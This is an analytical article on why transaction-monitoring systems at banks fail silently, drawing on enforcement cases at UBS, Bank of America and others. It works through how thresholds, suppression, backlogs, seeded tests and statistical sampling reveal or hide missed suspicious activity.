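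Retail accounts at UBS Financial Services, the US brokerage arm of the Swiss bank UBS, could hold only dollars. When a customer wired another currency abroad, the firm took dollars from the customer's account and handled the foreign-currency wire separately. Its old monitoring system recorded the dollars leaving but not who received the money or in which country. US regulators had already taken action over this weakness in 2018. According to FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2026), the firm then failed to properly monitor more than 61,500 foreign-currency wires, worth over $10.5 billion, between January 2019 and June 2023.

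Most of that total comes from a known failure, not a silent one. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2026) attributes about 52,000 of the wires to the period before February 2021, when UBS was still using the system it knew to be inadequate. The known failure did, however, include a silent one. For one group of accounts, UBS staff assembled a report in Excel by hand, and for about two years the code behind it undercounted the value of customers' wires, so hundreds of transactions that should have raised alerts did not.

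In February 2021 UBS started using a new automated monitor, which was supposed to solve the problem. The SEC and FinCEN found several new faults:

- Some systems sent the monitor a 4 p.m. file instead of the complete file from the end of the day.
- A payments team changed a label from "FX RECEIVED" to "FX RCVD". The software no longer recognised those wires as foreign-currency transactions and stopped sending them.
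- UBS stored the details of the other party separately from the wire, often with no shared reference number. The program that matched the two could fail over something as small as a rounded exchange rate.
- Weekend files did not merge with Monday's.

The monitor also had no exception queue to hold records that the software couldn't process until someone could look at them. UBS therefore had nothing to investigate, unlike Metro Bank, which had overfull folders.

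Estimates of the gap depend on what is counted. The SEC found that UBS failed to adequately monitor more than 8,000 of about 190,000 wires under the new system, or 4% by number but 20% by value. FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, found that the monitor omitted about 33% of the foreign-currency wires in one group of retail accounts. UBS's own one-month sample from early 2022 showed that just over 5% of wires were missing entirely and about another 12% lacked details of the other party. A rule that used only amounts would have covered about 95% of that month's wires, and a rule that also used the recipient's identity would have covered about 83%.

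UBS reported monthly on the new model's performance and found no problems. FinCEN explains that no team was responsible for tracing the data all the way back to its source. UBS began to understand the gaps only around May 2022, after regulators asked whether the new system was monitoring these wires.

### Why partial failures last

The FCA suggests that working alerts gave Firms B and C "(false) comfort". Their confidence had some basis, since an alert proves that some data reached a rule and that the rule fired, but it is only weak evidence that the rest of the data arrived or that the other rules work.

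Suppose an operator believes there is a 90% chance that a monitor works fully, a 5% chance that it has partly failed and a 5% chance that it is completely dead. A batch of good alerts then arrives, which rules out a dead monitor. A partly failed monitor produces good alerts almost as readily as a healthy one, so the odds between those two possibilities stay at about 18 to 1. The operator is right to be more confident that the monitor works fully, since the chance of that rises from 90% to 94.7%, but the chance that it has partly failed also rises, from 5% to 5.3%.

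More alerts of the same kind do not help find missing data or faulty logic, and neither does a performance report that uses only the data inside the monitor. At Coinbase, 16 of the 21 rules continued to work, and at Metro Bank, about 94% of transactions reached the monitor, so anyone who judged these monitors by their output would have seen a lot of normal activity.

The missing data is also unlikely to be a random sample. The imaginary bank that lost half its feed lost the same proportion of suspicious and innocent payments. Real gaps tend to follow technical boundaries and affect particular groups, such as clients with sponsored access, accounts that customers use on the day they open them, or wires that miss a 4 p.m. file. Recall can therefore fall by much more or much less than coverage. The wires that UBS missed were on average far larger than the rest, so a gap of 4% by number was a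 larger share by value.

False reassurance doesn't explain every case. Firm A's insider-dealing rule raised no alerts for over three years, so its output can't have reassured anyone. The firm may have judged the system by alerts from other rules, but it could have noticed the zero if it had counted alerts for each rule. Metro Bank had plenty of warning signs, but its failure lasted partly because the evidence was hard to interpret and partly because the people with the authority to act on it did not pursue it.

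### What the known cases cannot show

| Case | Time undetected | What exposed it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Firm A | Over 3 years | An enquiry from the regulator |
| Firm B | Several years | A suspicion raised by trading staff |
| Firm C | Several years | Not published |
| JPMorgan | About 7 years | Work to connect a new exchange |
| Coinbase Europe | About 10 months for one error, 17 for two others | Compliance testing and an outside review |
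| Metro Bank | Almost 3 years | A test of a different system |
| UBS (new monitor) | About 15 months | Questions from regulators |

Nobody found the fault by working through alerts in any of the six cases with a published explanation. This supports the argument about false comfort, but the table can't be used to estimate how common such faults are, because it includes only faults that someone found and that a regulator learned of and chose to publish. The seven known failures could be out of a total of ten, if 70% of failures are found and published, or out of 1,000, if only 0.7% are. Similarly, banks can't calculate their recall because nobody has counted the misses.

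The durations in the table are not typical either. The FCA reports that some firms find and fix such faults within weeks and others take several months, and that periods of two years or more are extreme. Regulators have more reason to publish the long and serious cases, which makes the table's average too high. But the table also omits faults that nobody has found yet, some of which may already have lasted longer than any it lists.

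Counting how often each detection method appears in the right-hand column would also be a poor way to rank them. Regulators' questions exposed two of these failures, but there is no count of how often such questions left a fault hidden. The kinds of fault in the table may be unrepresentative too. A missing feed is easy to prove by comparing two sets of records, but a rule with one condition too many leaves no rejected records behind. Firm B might never have found its mistake if its trading staff had kept quiet.

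The problem seems to persist. Deane notes in *Market abuse regulation*, a guide from the accountancy firm Grant Thornton, that the FCA's priorities for 2026 still mention weaknesses in data feeds and alert calibration. Estimating how common these failures are would require testing the monitors at a random sample of firms, including those where nobody suspects a problem. The FCA's 2023 review of nine investment banks examined how the banks tested their models, but not how many of the models worked.

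## Thresholds, suppressed alerts and unreviewed alerts

The monitors at Firm B and Metro Bank produced no signal for the activity they missed. Monitoring can also fail when a monitor detects something odd but nobody examines it. The signal may fall below a threshold, a suppression rule may discard or close the alert without human review, or the alert may wait in a queue that staff never clear.

These failures leave better evidence than a missing feed because the monitor has recorded the signals, so someone can examine a sample later. Staff at Bank of America examined such a sample and found many cases that the bank should have reported, but the bank took more than three years to change the setting responsible.

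### How Event Processor scored customers

The setting was in Event Processor, software that Bank of America built for itself. In an October 2026 FinCEN consent order, the bank admitted violations from January 2018 to July 2025, and Event Processor was central to them. In a June 2026 order against Merrill Lynch, a brokerage owned by Bank of America that relied on the same system, the SEC had already explained how the software worked.

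Other monitors raised the alerts, and employees could add referrals of their own. Event Processor then decided which of them an investigator would see:

1. It grouped related alerts, generally by customer.
2. It gave each group a risk score in points.
3. If the score reached 20, it opened a case for an investigator.
4. If an alert turned 13 months old and its group had still not become a case, the alert "retired" and no longer counted. The newer alerts formed a new group.

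Grouping makes sense because several odd payments by the same customer within a year are stronger evidence than one, and one investigator can look at them together. But nobody investigated a group that stayed below 20 points, so whether a group was investigated depended heavily on how many points each risk factor earned. Legal 500's *Record Penalty Against Bank Of America Demonstrates That Core AML Violations Remain* (2026), a summary of FinCEN's findings, explains that people at the bank had originally chosen 20 by judgement. The bank's own tests repeatedly showed that some high-risk factors earned just one point.

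Suppose a company deposits a batch of round-dollar money orders every month and wires money to a high-risk country every third month, starting in the first. Each deposit and each wire raises an alert worth one point, and the points add up. The last column shows the result if each wire earned two points instead.

| End of month | Deposit alerts that count | Wire alerts that count | Score | Score with two points per wire |
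| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| 7 | 7 | 3 | 10 | 13 |
| 10 | 10 | 4 | 14 | 18 |
| 12 | 12 | 4 | 16 | 20 (case opens) |
| 13 | 13 | 5 | 18 | |
| 14 | 13 | 4 | 17 | |

From month 14 on, an old alert drops out of the score whenever a new one is added, so the score stays at 17 or 18. After five years the company has set off 80 alerts, and no investigator has seen any of them.

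More generally, a customer who earns a steady p points a month can never have more than 13p points at once, so reaching 20 takes at least 20/13, or about 1.54, points a month. A customer who launders money but earns points at a steady rate below that never reaches the threshold, however long the laundering goes on. With two points per wire, the same company would have become a case in month 12, so changing one weight can matter as much as changing the threshold.

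### What the bank's tests showed

Bank of America and Merrill regularly sampled groups that had scored below 20 and estimated what share would have led to a suspicious activity report if someone had investigated them. According to Legal 500, this share, called the yield, was 38% to 45% for groups that scored just below 20.

At Merrill, the SEC found that some groups scoring below the threshold of 20 had higher yields than groups at or above it. The score was therefore ranking some groups in the wrong order, which is a worse problem than a misplaced threshold. Suppose one set of groups above the threshold has a yield of 30% and another set below it has a yield of 42%. Moving 100 investigations from the first set to the second would produce 12 more reports without adding any investigations. Better weights would therefore have helped even if the bank could not hire more investigators.

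In 2021 the bank recalibrated the weights, on balance lowering them. With a fixed threshold, this has the same effect as raising the threshold. If every weight fell by a fifth, a group would need 25 points under the old weights to reach 20 under the new ones. The bank described the exercise as "case load reduction" with a "permissible" loss of reports. In 2023 a test that had earlier given unfavourable results was repeated, and the software was found to be working as intended, but the bank still lowered the threshold that December.

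It then reviewed groups that had fallen below the old threshold and found nearly 8,900 missed reports covering almost $4 billion. Merrill's share was hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the SEC. It included transfers with no apparent purpose, cash transactions that looked structured, and activity by people who had already been the subject of a report.

Yields of 38% to 45% can't have been typical of everything below the threshold. *Bank of America was fined $1.2 billion for systemic violations*, a ua.news article that cites FinCEN, reports that the bank expected its new settings to add about 16,000 investigations a month, or 192,000 a year. At a 38% yield, these would produce about 73,000 reports a year, eight times the total from the lookback. If the lookback covered one year of such groups, the average yield was a little under 5%. If it covered only selected groups, as it may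 have, the yield was higher. The numbers are consistent with a system that handled most low-scoring groups reasonably and a few kinds very badly, though this is my best guess and not a measurement.

By April 2020 at the latest, the people who read the test results could see this failure. An investigator could still miss it, because investigators saw only the groups that reached 20 and could not tell from them what was happening below 20.

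### What "18% to 44%" measures

The OCC issued its own order against Bank of America in October 2026. One of its findings is a range of 18% to 44% for 2019 to 2023, but published summaries differ on what this is a percentage of.

Crowley and Priamursky (2026), in *What A $1.2 Billion Lesson Means For Your AI Strategy*, written for the US law firm Lowenstein Sandler, describe the 18% to 44% range as the share of suspicious activity that the system captured but never escalated to investigation. The firm's *AML Regulatory Roundup* (2026), published the same day, describes it as the share of potentially suspicious activity on which the bank filed no report, partly because it had too few investigators. *Kara para aklamaya göz yumdular*, an article in the Turkish business magazine Ekonomist, says the bank failed to report 18% to 44% of the activity that it did not send to investigators.

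The range in the Turkish version is most likely a yield, meaning that 18% to 44% of the uninvestigated activity would have led to a report if someone had looked. The literal reading is odd because, if nobody investigated the activity, one would expect the bank to have filed no reports on nearly all of it. A yield would also fit the bank's sampling tests, and Ekonomist adds that the figures came from reports to the bank's senior managers. However, this interpretation relies on a second-hand news story.

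The choice makes a large difference. Suppose a bank files 4,000 reports and has 30,000 groups below its threshold. If 18% to 44% is the share of suspicious activity that the bank failed to escalate, it escalated between 56% and 82%. If the range is the share of below-threshold groups that warranted a report, the bank missed between 5,400 and 13,200 reports, and the 4,000 it filed are only 23% to 43% of those it should have filed. Quoting the range as a rate of missed cases may therefore understate the problem.

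The dollar figures also need careful reading. *OCC Hits Bank of America With Record $750 Million Penalty* (2026) reports that the OCC found the bank failed to properly monitor trillions of dollars in transactions. FinCEN put the suspicious transactions that the bank did not report on time at more than $5 billion. The larger figure covers activity that went through weak checks, most of which was presumably innocent.

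### What a lower threshold could not fix

Lowering the threshold helps only if the system assigns points to the activity. Legal 500 reports that Event Processor had limited coverage of deposits of negotiable instruments, such as cheques and money orders, which entitle the holder to payment. The bank also did not distinguish money orders from other negotiable instruments.

Two of its customers, which ran online car auctions, received more than 680,000 money orders between October 2020 and May 2025. These formed about 220,000 suspicious sets worth over $660 million. The sets often came to just under $3,000, the amount at which identification requirements apply. About a third had ties to the US southwest border, and the pattern matched a known scheme in which criminals buy cars with illicit money and export them.

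Many of the transactions with the hallmarks of Chinese money-laundering networks went through after December 2023, when the lower threshold was already in force. Ekonomist also reports that OCC examiners found ten accounts with signs of trade-based laundering in a small sample of the bank's $102 billion credit-card portfolio. When the bank reviewed these accounts at the OCC's request, it reported hundreds of millions of dollars in suspicious transactions from just five of them.

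### Suppression

Suppression removes a signal that a threshold would only hold back until there was more evidence. Banks have good reasons to suppress some alerts. If a customer pays a supplier every week and the supplier's name resembles that of a company under sanctions, an analyst might have to clear the same false alarm 52 times a year.

According to Crowley and Priamursky, Bank of America's system had a rule that automatically released a payment if the alert matched criteria that an analyst had previously cleared as a false positive. The rule was probably part of sanctions screening, which can hold a payment until someone clears it.

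When a system reuses an analyst's decision, one mistake can let many payments through. Suppose analysts wrongly clear 5% of the payments they should stop, and a sanctioned company sends 20 payments. The chance that all 20 get through is practically zero if analysts judge each payment separately and their errors are independent, but it is 5% if the system applies the first decision to the rest. An analyst who clears a payment may not know that the decision will apply to every similar payment afterwards.

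Even a correct clearance can go out of date. Lowenstein Sandler reports that the bank failed to update its sanctions lists in real time, one of several problems behind 475 apparent violations found by the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control. If a bank adds a company to its list but leaves an old clearance for that company in force, the new entry may have no effect. Under a safer rule, a bank would cancel a clearance whenever the list or the customer's details change, give every clearance an expiry date, and send a sample of the released payments to an analyst.

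Bank of America also suppressed signals by scoring structuring and certain cash-machine activity at zero points for some "exempt" customers. The term probably refers to established businesses for which US banks may skip the routine reports on cash transactions above $10,000. That exemption does not cover suspicious activity reports, so it gave the bank no reason to ignore structuring.

A case opens when a customer's alerts total 20 points within 13 months, so twenty one-point alerts are enough, but zero-point alerts can never open a case, however many there are. The structuring factor scored zero for exempt customers, so it could contribute no more than Firm A's insider-dealing rule, which could not fire without its news feed. Other factors could still bring an exempt customer to 20 points, but nothing in the resulting case would show that some of the evidence had scored zero. Crowley and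 Priamursky recommend handling exemptions separately from the monitoring logic.

Automatic closure is a third way to suppress alerts, and the retirement of alerts after 13 months was a form of it. Someone can later check an analyst's reason for closing an alert, but a timer closes alerts only because of their age. Of the imaginary company's 80 alerts, 63 would have retired within five years, and those retirements kept its score below 20.

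A timer can be reasonable for weak signals that lose their value over time, but the bank then needs to investigate a sample of the retired alerts to know what it is discarding. Counting them would not be enough, because a large number could mean either that the monitor raises many false alarms or that the threshold is too high.

### Queues and alert fatigue

An alert that meets the threshold and isn't suppressed can still go unreviewed. In 2024 Bank of America had a backlog of 200,000 system-generated alerts with no assigned investigator, according to Crowley and Priamursky. The bank had lowered its threshold shortly before, which may explain part of the backlog.

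Legal 500 reports that the bank expected the lower threshold to double its investigations. Since the forecast was for 16,000 extra investigations a month, the total would be about 32,000 a month. At that rate, clearing the 200,000 alerts would take more than six months if each needed its own investigation and the bank worked on no new cases. It would take less time if many of the alerts concerned the same customers.

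A backlog of unreviewed alerts is easy to count, so it is not in itself a silent failure, but it can still distort what managers see. The share of investigated cases that lead to reports stays the same however many others are waiting. The 30-day filing period also does little to expose the backlog, because it can't start until someone reviews an alert.

Alert queues can also grow because the business grows. In May 2026 the OCC (2026) announced an order against Community Federal Savings Bank in New York for deficiencies in its money-laundering controls, including violations of the rules on suspicious activity reports. Willkie's *OCC orders NY-based bank to improve AML compliance controls* (2026) notes that the bank's size and payment processing had increased significantly since 2020. If a bank triples its payments and keeps the same rules and customer mix, it should expect three times as many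 alerts, and a team that could only just keep up before would leave two thirds of them unreviewed.

Managers may respond by asking analysts to work faster. This risks alert fatigue, in which people who see repeated false alarms pay less attention to each alert. An analyst may then close an alert after a minute without properly examining it, and this looks the same as a careful review in the bank's records.

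The imaginary bank has 1,000 suspicious payments, and its monitor raises 5,000 alerts, 400 of them true. Its analysts wrongly close 10% of the true alerts. The bank then lowers its threshold without hiring anyone, so its analysts have half as much time per alert and wrongly close 30% of the true alerts.

| | Old threshold | Lower threshold, same staff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alerts | 5,000 | 10,000 |
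| True alerts | 400 | 500 |
| True alerts wrongly closed | 40 | 150 |
| Reports filed on true cases | 360 | 350 |
| Recall of the monitor | 40% | 50% |
| Share of suspicious payments reported | 36% | 35% |

The monitor has improved and the bank reports slightly less crime. The error rates are invented, and a smaller rise would leave the bank better off. But the example shows why a threshold can't be judged separately from the people who review its alerts.

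The effects of fatigue are also hard to see in the records, because the 150 wrongly closed alerts appear there as false alarms. This makes the monitor look less precise than it is and strengthens the case for raising the threshold again. If the system applies past clearances to later payments, it will repeat some of these mistakes.

It is unclear how much alert fatigue contributed at Bank of America. The OCC criticized the bank for too few investigators and inadequate training, and either could lead staff to close alerts wrongly even without fatigue. In December 2024 the OCC had already listed staffing, training and transaction monitoring among the bank's unsafe or unsound practices.

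### "Every threshold misses something"

A bank in this position could object that regulators are asking for the impossible. Every threshold leaves some suspicious activity below it, and anyone who samples there will find some. The FFIEC manual and the Wolfsberg Group both accept this.

The bank could add that a report it failed to file did not necessarily involve a crime. If law enforcement followed up on 4% of the 8,900 reports from the lookback, the median rate in the Bank Policy Institute's survey, it would make about 360 inquiries. The decision to file is also subjective, so a cautious reviewer could find more to report in the same sample.

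These are good arguments against demanding a threshold that misses nothing, but they are a much weaker defence of Event Processor. If 750 extra people handled 16,000 extra investigations a month, each would complete about 21, or roughly one per working day. At yields of 38% to 45%, each would produce eight to ten additional reports a month, compared with about one at a yield of 5%. A bank could reasonably argue that one extra report a month isn't worth a salary, but it would be hard to say the same of eight to ten.

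Limited staff can justify investigating fewer groups, but not skipping groups below the line that had higher yields than some above it. It also doesn't justify giving structuring zero points, since that decision did not depend on how strong the evidence was.

In 2023 FINRA fined Merrill because it had used the wrong threshold for reporting suspicious activity for more than ten years and failed to file nearly 1,500 reports. The threshold was $25,000 when it should have been $5,000, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Merrill, BofA Fined $12M for Suspicious Activity Report Failures* (2023). Comparing the setting with the regulation would have revealed the error. But no regulation specifies the right number of points for Event Processor, so a bank that chooses 20 must justify that choice itself.

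### What makes a threshold defensible

The justification has to start with a stated limit on how many cases the bank is prepared to miss. Legal 500 reports that Bank of America had no objective tolerance of this kind for most of the period. The "permissible" loss of reports in its 2021 recalibration differs from such a tolerance because the bank framed that exercise around reducing its caseload, whereas a tolerance is meant to limit how far a bank can reduce it.

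Suppose a bank sorts a month's groups by score and estimates the yield of each band by investigating a sample.

| Score | Groups | Yield | Reports if the bank investigates all of them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 or more | 1,000 | 35% | 350 |
| 15 to 19 | 500 | 40% | 200 |
| 10 to 14 | 1,500 | 8% | 120 |
| Below 10 | 7,000 | 1% | 70 |
| Total | 10,000 | | 740 |

With a threshold of 20, the bank misses 390 of 740 reports, or 53%. It misses 26% with a threshold of 15 and 9% with a threshold of 10. If each investigator completes 21 cases a month, the bank needs about 48 investigators at a threshold of 20, 71 at 15 and 143 at 10.

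A bank with a tolerance of 10% must either set the threshold at 10 and employ 143 investigators or find better weights. A bank that sets the threshold to suit its existing 48 investigators will choose 20 and miss more than half of the reports. Choosing the middle threshold over the lowest is easy to defend, because the first 23 or so extra investigators find 200 reports and the next 72 find only 120. Staying at 20 is hard to defend, because the band just below that threshold has a higher yield than the groups above it.

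The evidence has to cover each type of risk as well as each band of scores. The 7,000 groups scoring below 10 have an average yield of 1%, but they could include 100 groups with a yield of 50% and 6,900 with almost none. Giving high-risk factors a weight of only one point would produce a high-yield subset like this among the low scores. The estimates also become outdated when the bank gains new kinds of customers or criminals change their methods.

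Even good evidence of this sort covers only activity that raised an alert. The bands in the table exclude payments that never reached a working rule, so a bank that misses 9% of the reports in the table does not have 91% recall.

Staffing is the last and most expensive step. At an assumed cost of $100,000 each per year, 750 additional people would have cost Bank of America $450 million over the six years from 2018 to 2023. This is consistent with FinCEN's finding, reported by Legal 500, that the bank probably saved hundreds of millions of dollars in compliance costs. A bank that can't hire that many investigators at once can reasonably lower a threshold in stages, starting with the groups that have the highest yields. Until it has finished, its managers should have an estimate of how many reports they are still missing.

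## How silent failures are found

A bank that wants to know what its monitor misses has to check whether data arrives, rules run and alerts reach a person. It also has to estimate how many cases the monitor misses even when it works as designed. The checks are mostly easy to run and give clear results, while the estimates need human reviewers and have wide margins of error. It makes sense to do the checks first, because an estimate made while half the data is missing goes out of date as soon as someone reconnects the feed.

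### Signals that should arrive on schedule

A monitor can send a signal at fixed intervals to a separate system, which raises an alarm if the signal doesn't arrive. The operator then doesn't have to notice that something is missing.

The fire code in the United States requires commercial fire alarms to send automatic test signals to a monitoring station. Security Sales & Integration's *Supervision Is Never Optional in Central Station Monitoring* (2026), a trade-press column, describes an alarm panel that failed to send its test signal for months. The station's software detected this, but someone had set the account to "log only", so nobody acted. The annual inspection records did not mention the setting. The columnist has worked on many such cases, including one in which a fire destroyed the building, and suspects that firms use the setting to save work. Detecting a missing signal therefore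 helps only if someone has to respond to it and nobody can quietly suppress the alarm.

A system may also be silent because it has nothing to send. *Monitoring and alerting* (2020), a design document for the UK government's email alerts, describes software that could send over 10 million emails a day. Outside office hours, engineers relied on a check that looked in a Gmail inbox for emails about new travel advice. The check did nothing when nobody published travel advice, so the system could break overnight without raising an alarm. On busy days, the check raised false alarms when emails were merely late.

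The engineers proposed alarms for work that should happen no matter how busy the system is. For example, they would get a call if the software had not created the record for a scheduled digest within two hours. For jobs that run only on demand, the alarm would go off after 30 minutes without a success, but only if work was waiting.

They also planned to retire the inbox check, partly because other teams already monitored publishing and delivery. Retiring it would reduce false alarms but would be risky for a bank, where records often get lost between systems that each look healthy to their own team. A bank would do better to keep testing the whole path by sending a test case through it on a schedule, so that the test also runs on quiet days.

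Operators can apply the same idea to a single rule by counting its alerts. If a rule raises two alerts a month on average, and they occur independently, the chance of a month with none is e^(−2), or 14%. The chance of three such months in a row is e^(−6), or about 0.25%, so by then someone should examine the rule. But a rule that fires once a year on average has a 37% chance of staying silent for a year, so only a test case can show whether it still works.

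### Comparing the source with the monitor

Reconciliation compares the records that left a source system with those that reached the monitor. If the imaginary bank loses 2% of its feed, the counts show 1,000,000 payments at the source and 980,000 at the monitor. That gap is much easier to distinguish from ordinary variation than the small drop in alerts.

Record counts can match by accident even when payments are missing. If a feed of a million payments loses 20,000 and sends another 20,000 twice, the sending and receiving systems both count a million. Comparing total values would probably reveal the problem, and matching each payment by its reference number would also identify the missing ones.

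A record can also arrive without the information a rule needs. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke describes UBS's foreign-currency wires as unmonitored, but most of them were missing only the recipient's details, so UBS might not have noticed the problem by simply counting records. It also needed to check how many records contained those details.

Many monitoring programmes fail quietly at this stage, according to an article on Mondaq, a website that publishes articles by professional firms. The article cites Wise US, a money-transfer company that five state regulators fined $4.2 million in July 2025 over deficient suspicious activity reports and problems with the integrity of its monitoring data.

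Reconciliation can find data losses only in the sources it includes, and JPMorgan had left out the exchange feeds that were failing. To catch such omissions, Legal 500 recommends periodic coverage assessments that map a bank's products and channels. For each product, the bank would identify which feed carries the transactions and which rules use them. This takes staff time whenever the bank adds a product, whereas software can do the daily reconciliation with little effort.

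### Seeded tests

Reconciliation shows that records arrived, but not that the rules process them. Testers can check the rules with a seeded test, in which they put a known true case through the live monitor and see whether it raises an alert.

The test has to start where real activity starts, so that it also covers the data feed. A tester at the imaginary bank could proceed as follows:

1. Open a test business account and send it $40,000 from abroad through the ordinary payment system.
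2. Send $36,000 onwards the next day, which should trigger the rule for money that passes quickly through an account.
3. Check that both payments reached the monitor and that it attached them to the right customer.
4. Check that the rule raised an alert and that an analyst escalated it.
5. Reveal the test before anyone files a report, and remove it from the bank's statistics.

If the case gets lost, the tester can see at which step.

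The choice of test cases matters as much as the path. At Firm B, a test with a frequently traded bond would have passed, because only a case with no trade on the day of the price move would have revealed the extra condition in the code. Testers should therefore work from the written description of what a rule is meant to catch, and vary each detail that should make no difference.

Software normally gives the same answer to the same case, so one successful test is enough to show that a written rule can fire. People are less consistent, so measuring how well they detect something takes many seeded cases.

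### False weapons in airport X-rays

Airports use a system called threat image projection to measure how well screeners, the security officers who inspect X-ray images of baggage, detect prohibited items. The system inserts a stored image of a bomb, gun or knife into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the item was fictional. If it was, the screener inspects the bag again without the inserted image. The system records each hit and miss.

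Seeding also changes the performance it measures. People are worse at spotting things that are rare, and real bombs almost never appear. False weapons give screeners more targets to find and regular feedback, which may make them better at finding real weapons.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed four years of data from 728 screeners at a European airport. The system inserted a fake threat into the images of 2.9% of bags, and the screeners saw 1,199,838 of these altered images. The study measured how reliably the scores distinguished good screeners from poor ones. A reliability of 0.7 means that 70% of the variation between screeners' scores reflects real differences, and the rest is chance, such as one screener getting easier images.

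If a test has reliability r₁, a test k times as long has reliability

r₂ = k·r₁ / (1 + (k − 1)·r₁).

This is the Spearman–Brown formula, and it fitted the airport's data well. In the first half-year, 93 images per screener were enough for a reliability of 0.7. By the formula, a reliability of 0.9 requires a test 3.9 times as long, or about 360 images. Buser and colleagues suggest about 100 images per screener for a first indication or for comparing groups, and more if the result has consequences for the screener, such as compulsory retraining.

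To test whether seeded scores predict how well screeners detect real threats, researchers compared the scores with results from 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners found the item in 79% of these tests. A screener whose seeded score was one standard deviation above average had about 1.5 times the odds of success, which would raise a 79% chance to about 85%. An earlier, much smaller study had found a moderate correlation in one dataset and none in another, so this sample is the best evidence that seeded scores predict real performance.

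The scores were also too high. Screeners detected a larger share of the seeded images than of the items in covert tests, and Buser and colleagues warn against expecting a screener who scores 90% to find 90% of real threats. The 79% doesn't measure detection of real threats either, because the airport's auditors chose what to hide and where.

Some seeded images are easy to spot because they look wrong. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 screeners rate 600 images. After correcting for how they had chosen the images, they found that 34% had a visible flaw or showed an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65% for false items among loose objects in a tray and 8% for those in a bag.

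The effect on scores seems to be small. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (2025), the same three researchers tested 83 other screeners on those images. They estimated that removing badly aligned items would raise the airport's miss rate only from 11.7% to 12.8%. The estimate still includes items in implausible hiding places, so it doesn't rule out a larger effect from unrealistic images as a whole.

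Screeners' familiarity with the images may be a bigger problem. The average score at the airport in the four-year study rose over time, and by the last half-year a screener's score needed 189 images to reach a reliability of 0.7, twice as many as at the start. The screeners may have improved or come to recognise the images, and the data could not separate these explanations. The researchers advise airports to replace more of the easy images when the average score approaches 90%.

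If the team that adjusts a bank's money-laundering rules knows the test cases, it can adjust the rules until every test passes without catching any more real laundering. Testers should therefore keep some cases secret and replace them regularly.

Banks could also seed their analysts' queues with test cases. This would expose the alert fatigue in the earlier example, which the bank's records did not show. If testers added 100 convincing true cases, they would expect analysts to wrongly close about 10 under the old threshold and 30 under the lower one. Chance would usually change these numbers by no more than six and nine respectively, so the test would distinguish the two rates. But it would not test the feed or the rules. False images at airports have the same limitation, since they test only the inspection of X-rays, while covert tests can also cover bag searches and pat-downs.

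### Retesting after every change

A successful test shows that the monitor worked that day. Any later change can break it, including one made by people who have never heard of the monitor, such as the payments team at UBS that shortened a label.

The FCA asks firms whether they carry out regression testing when they change other systems that could affect their surveillance. In a regression test, staff rerun a set of cases whose correct results are known after each change. If a case that used to raise an alert no longer does, they can look first at the latest change. Since a bank can't count on every team to announce its changes, it is safer to run the set every night as well.

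The main drawback of testing alerts is maintenance. The FCA encourages firms to tailor their alerts to different markets, but each tailored version needs its own test cases. The FCA also warns against testing so burdensome that it delays repairs.

### What nine banks tested

In 2023 the FCA examined how nine investment banks tested the monitors they use to detect client order front running, in which someone trades ahead of a client's order to profit from its effect on the price. The tests covered the calibration of parameters such as thresholds, and the model's logic, code and data. Most banks ran some kind of test every year and had formal procedures for it. The rest had a partly formal process or none.

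About half of the banks focused mainly on calibration. Where banks tested calibration separately from logic, code and data, they generally did it more often.

Calibration would not have revealed the faults at Firms A, B and C, which came from missing data or incorrect code. Suppose Firm B had tested whether its bond rule should require a price move of 4% or 6%. The coding mistake would have removed some alerts at both settings, so staff could have compared the results and chosen the better threshold without learning that the rule was broken. The Mondaq article likewise warns against mistaking tuning for validation, which also has to cover a model's assumptions, data and logic.

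Banks may prefer calibration to checking the code because calibration can save money by reducing false alarms, while a code check usually finds nothing. The review can't establish whether this is the reason, and the FCA acknowledges that the review covered only one type of alert at nine firms.

### Sampling what the monitor did not flag

A monitor can pass all these tests and still miss most of the crime, because criminals may use methods that no rule covers. People have to look at activity it did not flag to estimate how much it misses.

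In below-threshold sampling, which compliance staff also call below-the-line testing, reviewers examine cases that scored too low to raise an alert. This is efficient because cases just below the threshold are more likely to warrant an alert than cases chosen at random, and Bank of America's staff found many reportable cases this way. But the method misses payments that never reached the monitor, because they have no score, and it can miss payments that match no rule, because they may score zero.

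A random sample of all unflagged activity can include both, provided that testers draw it from the source system and not from the monitor's own records. But missed cases are rare. The imaginary bank has 600 among 995,000 unflagged payments, or about one in 1,660. Testers who review 1,000 of these payments have a 55% chance of finding no missed cases.

A clean sample still sets a limit on how many cases the monitor can be missing. If a share p of the unflagged payments are true cases, the chance that n randomly chosen payments include none is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample:

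(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 in the "rule of three" comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons and credited the statistician Hanley, who described it in 1983. Several published series of keyhole operations reported no major blood-vessel injuries that led to death or the loss of a limb. Depending on the size of the series, the true risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100.

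Suppose a bank has 10 million unflagged payments, and reviewers examine 10,000 of them at random and find nothing. The 95% upper limit on the share of missed cases is about 3/10,000, or 0.03%, which still allows about 3,000 missed cases. The real number may be much lower, or even zero, but the sample can't show that.

To lower the limit to 100 missed cases, the bank would need a clean sample of about 300,000 payments. At 15 minutes each, checking them would take 75,000 hours, or more than 40 people working for a year.

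The rule also assumes that reviewers recognise every true case they see. If they recognise only half, the limit doubles to 6,000. This is a serious problem with money laundering, because a single payment often looks innocent until someone examines the rest of the account.

If the sample contains missed cases, the bank can use them to estimate the total. If it finds four in 10,000, it would estimate 4,000 among the 10 million, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1,100 to 10,200.

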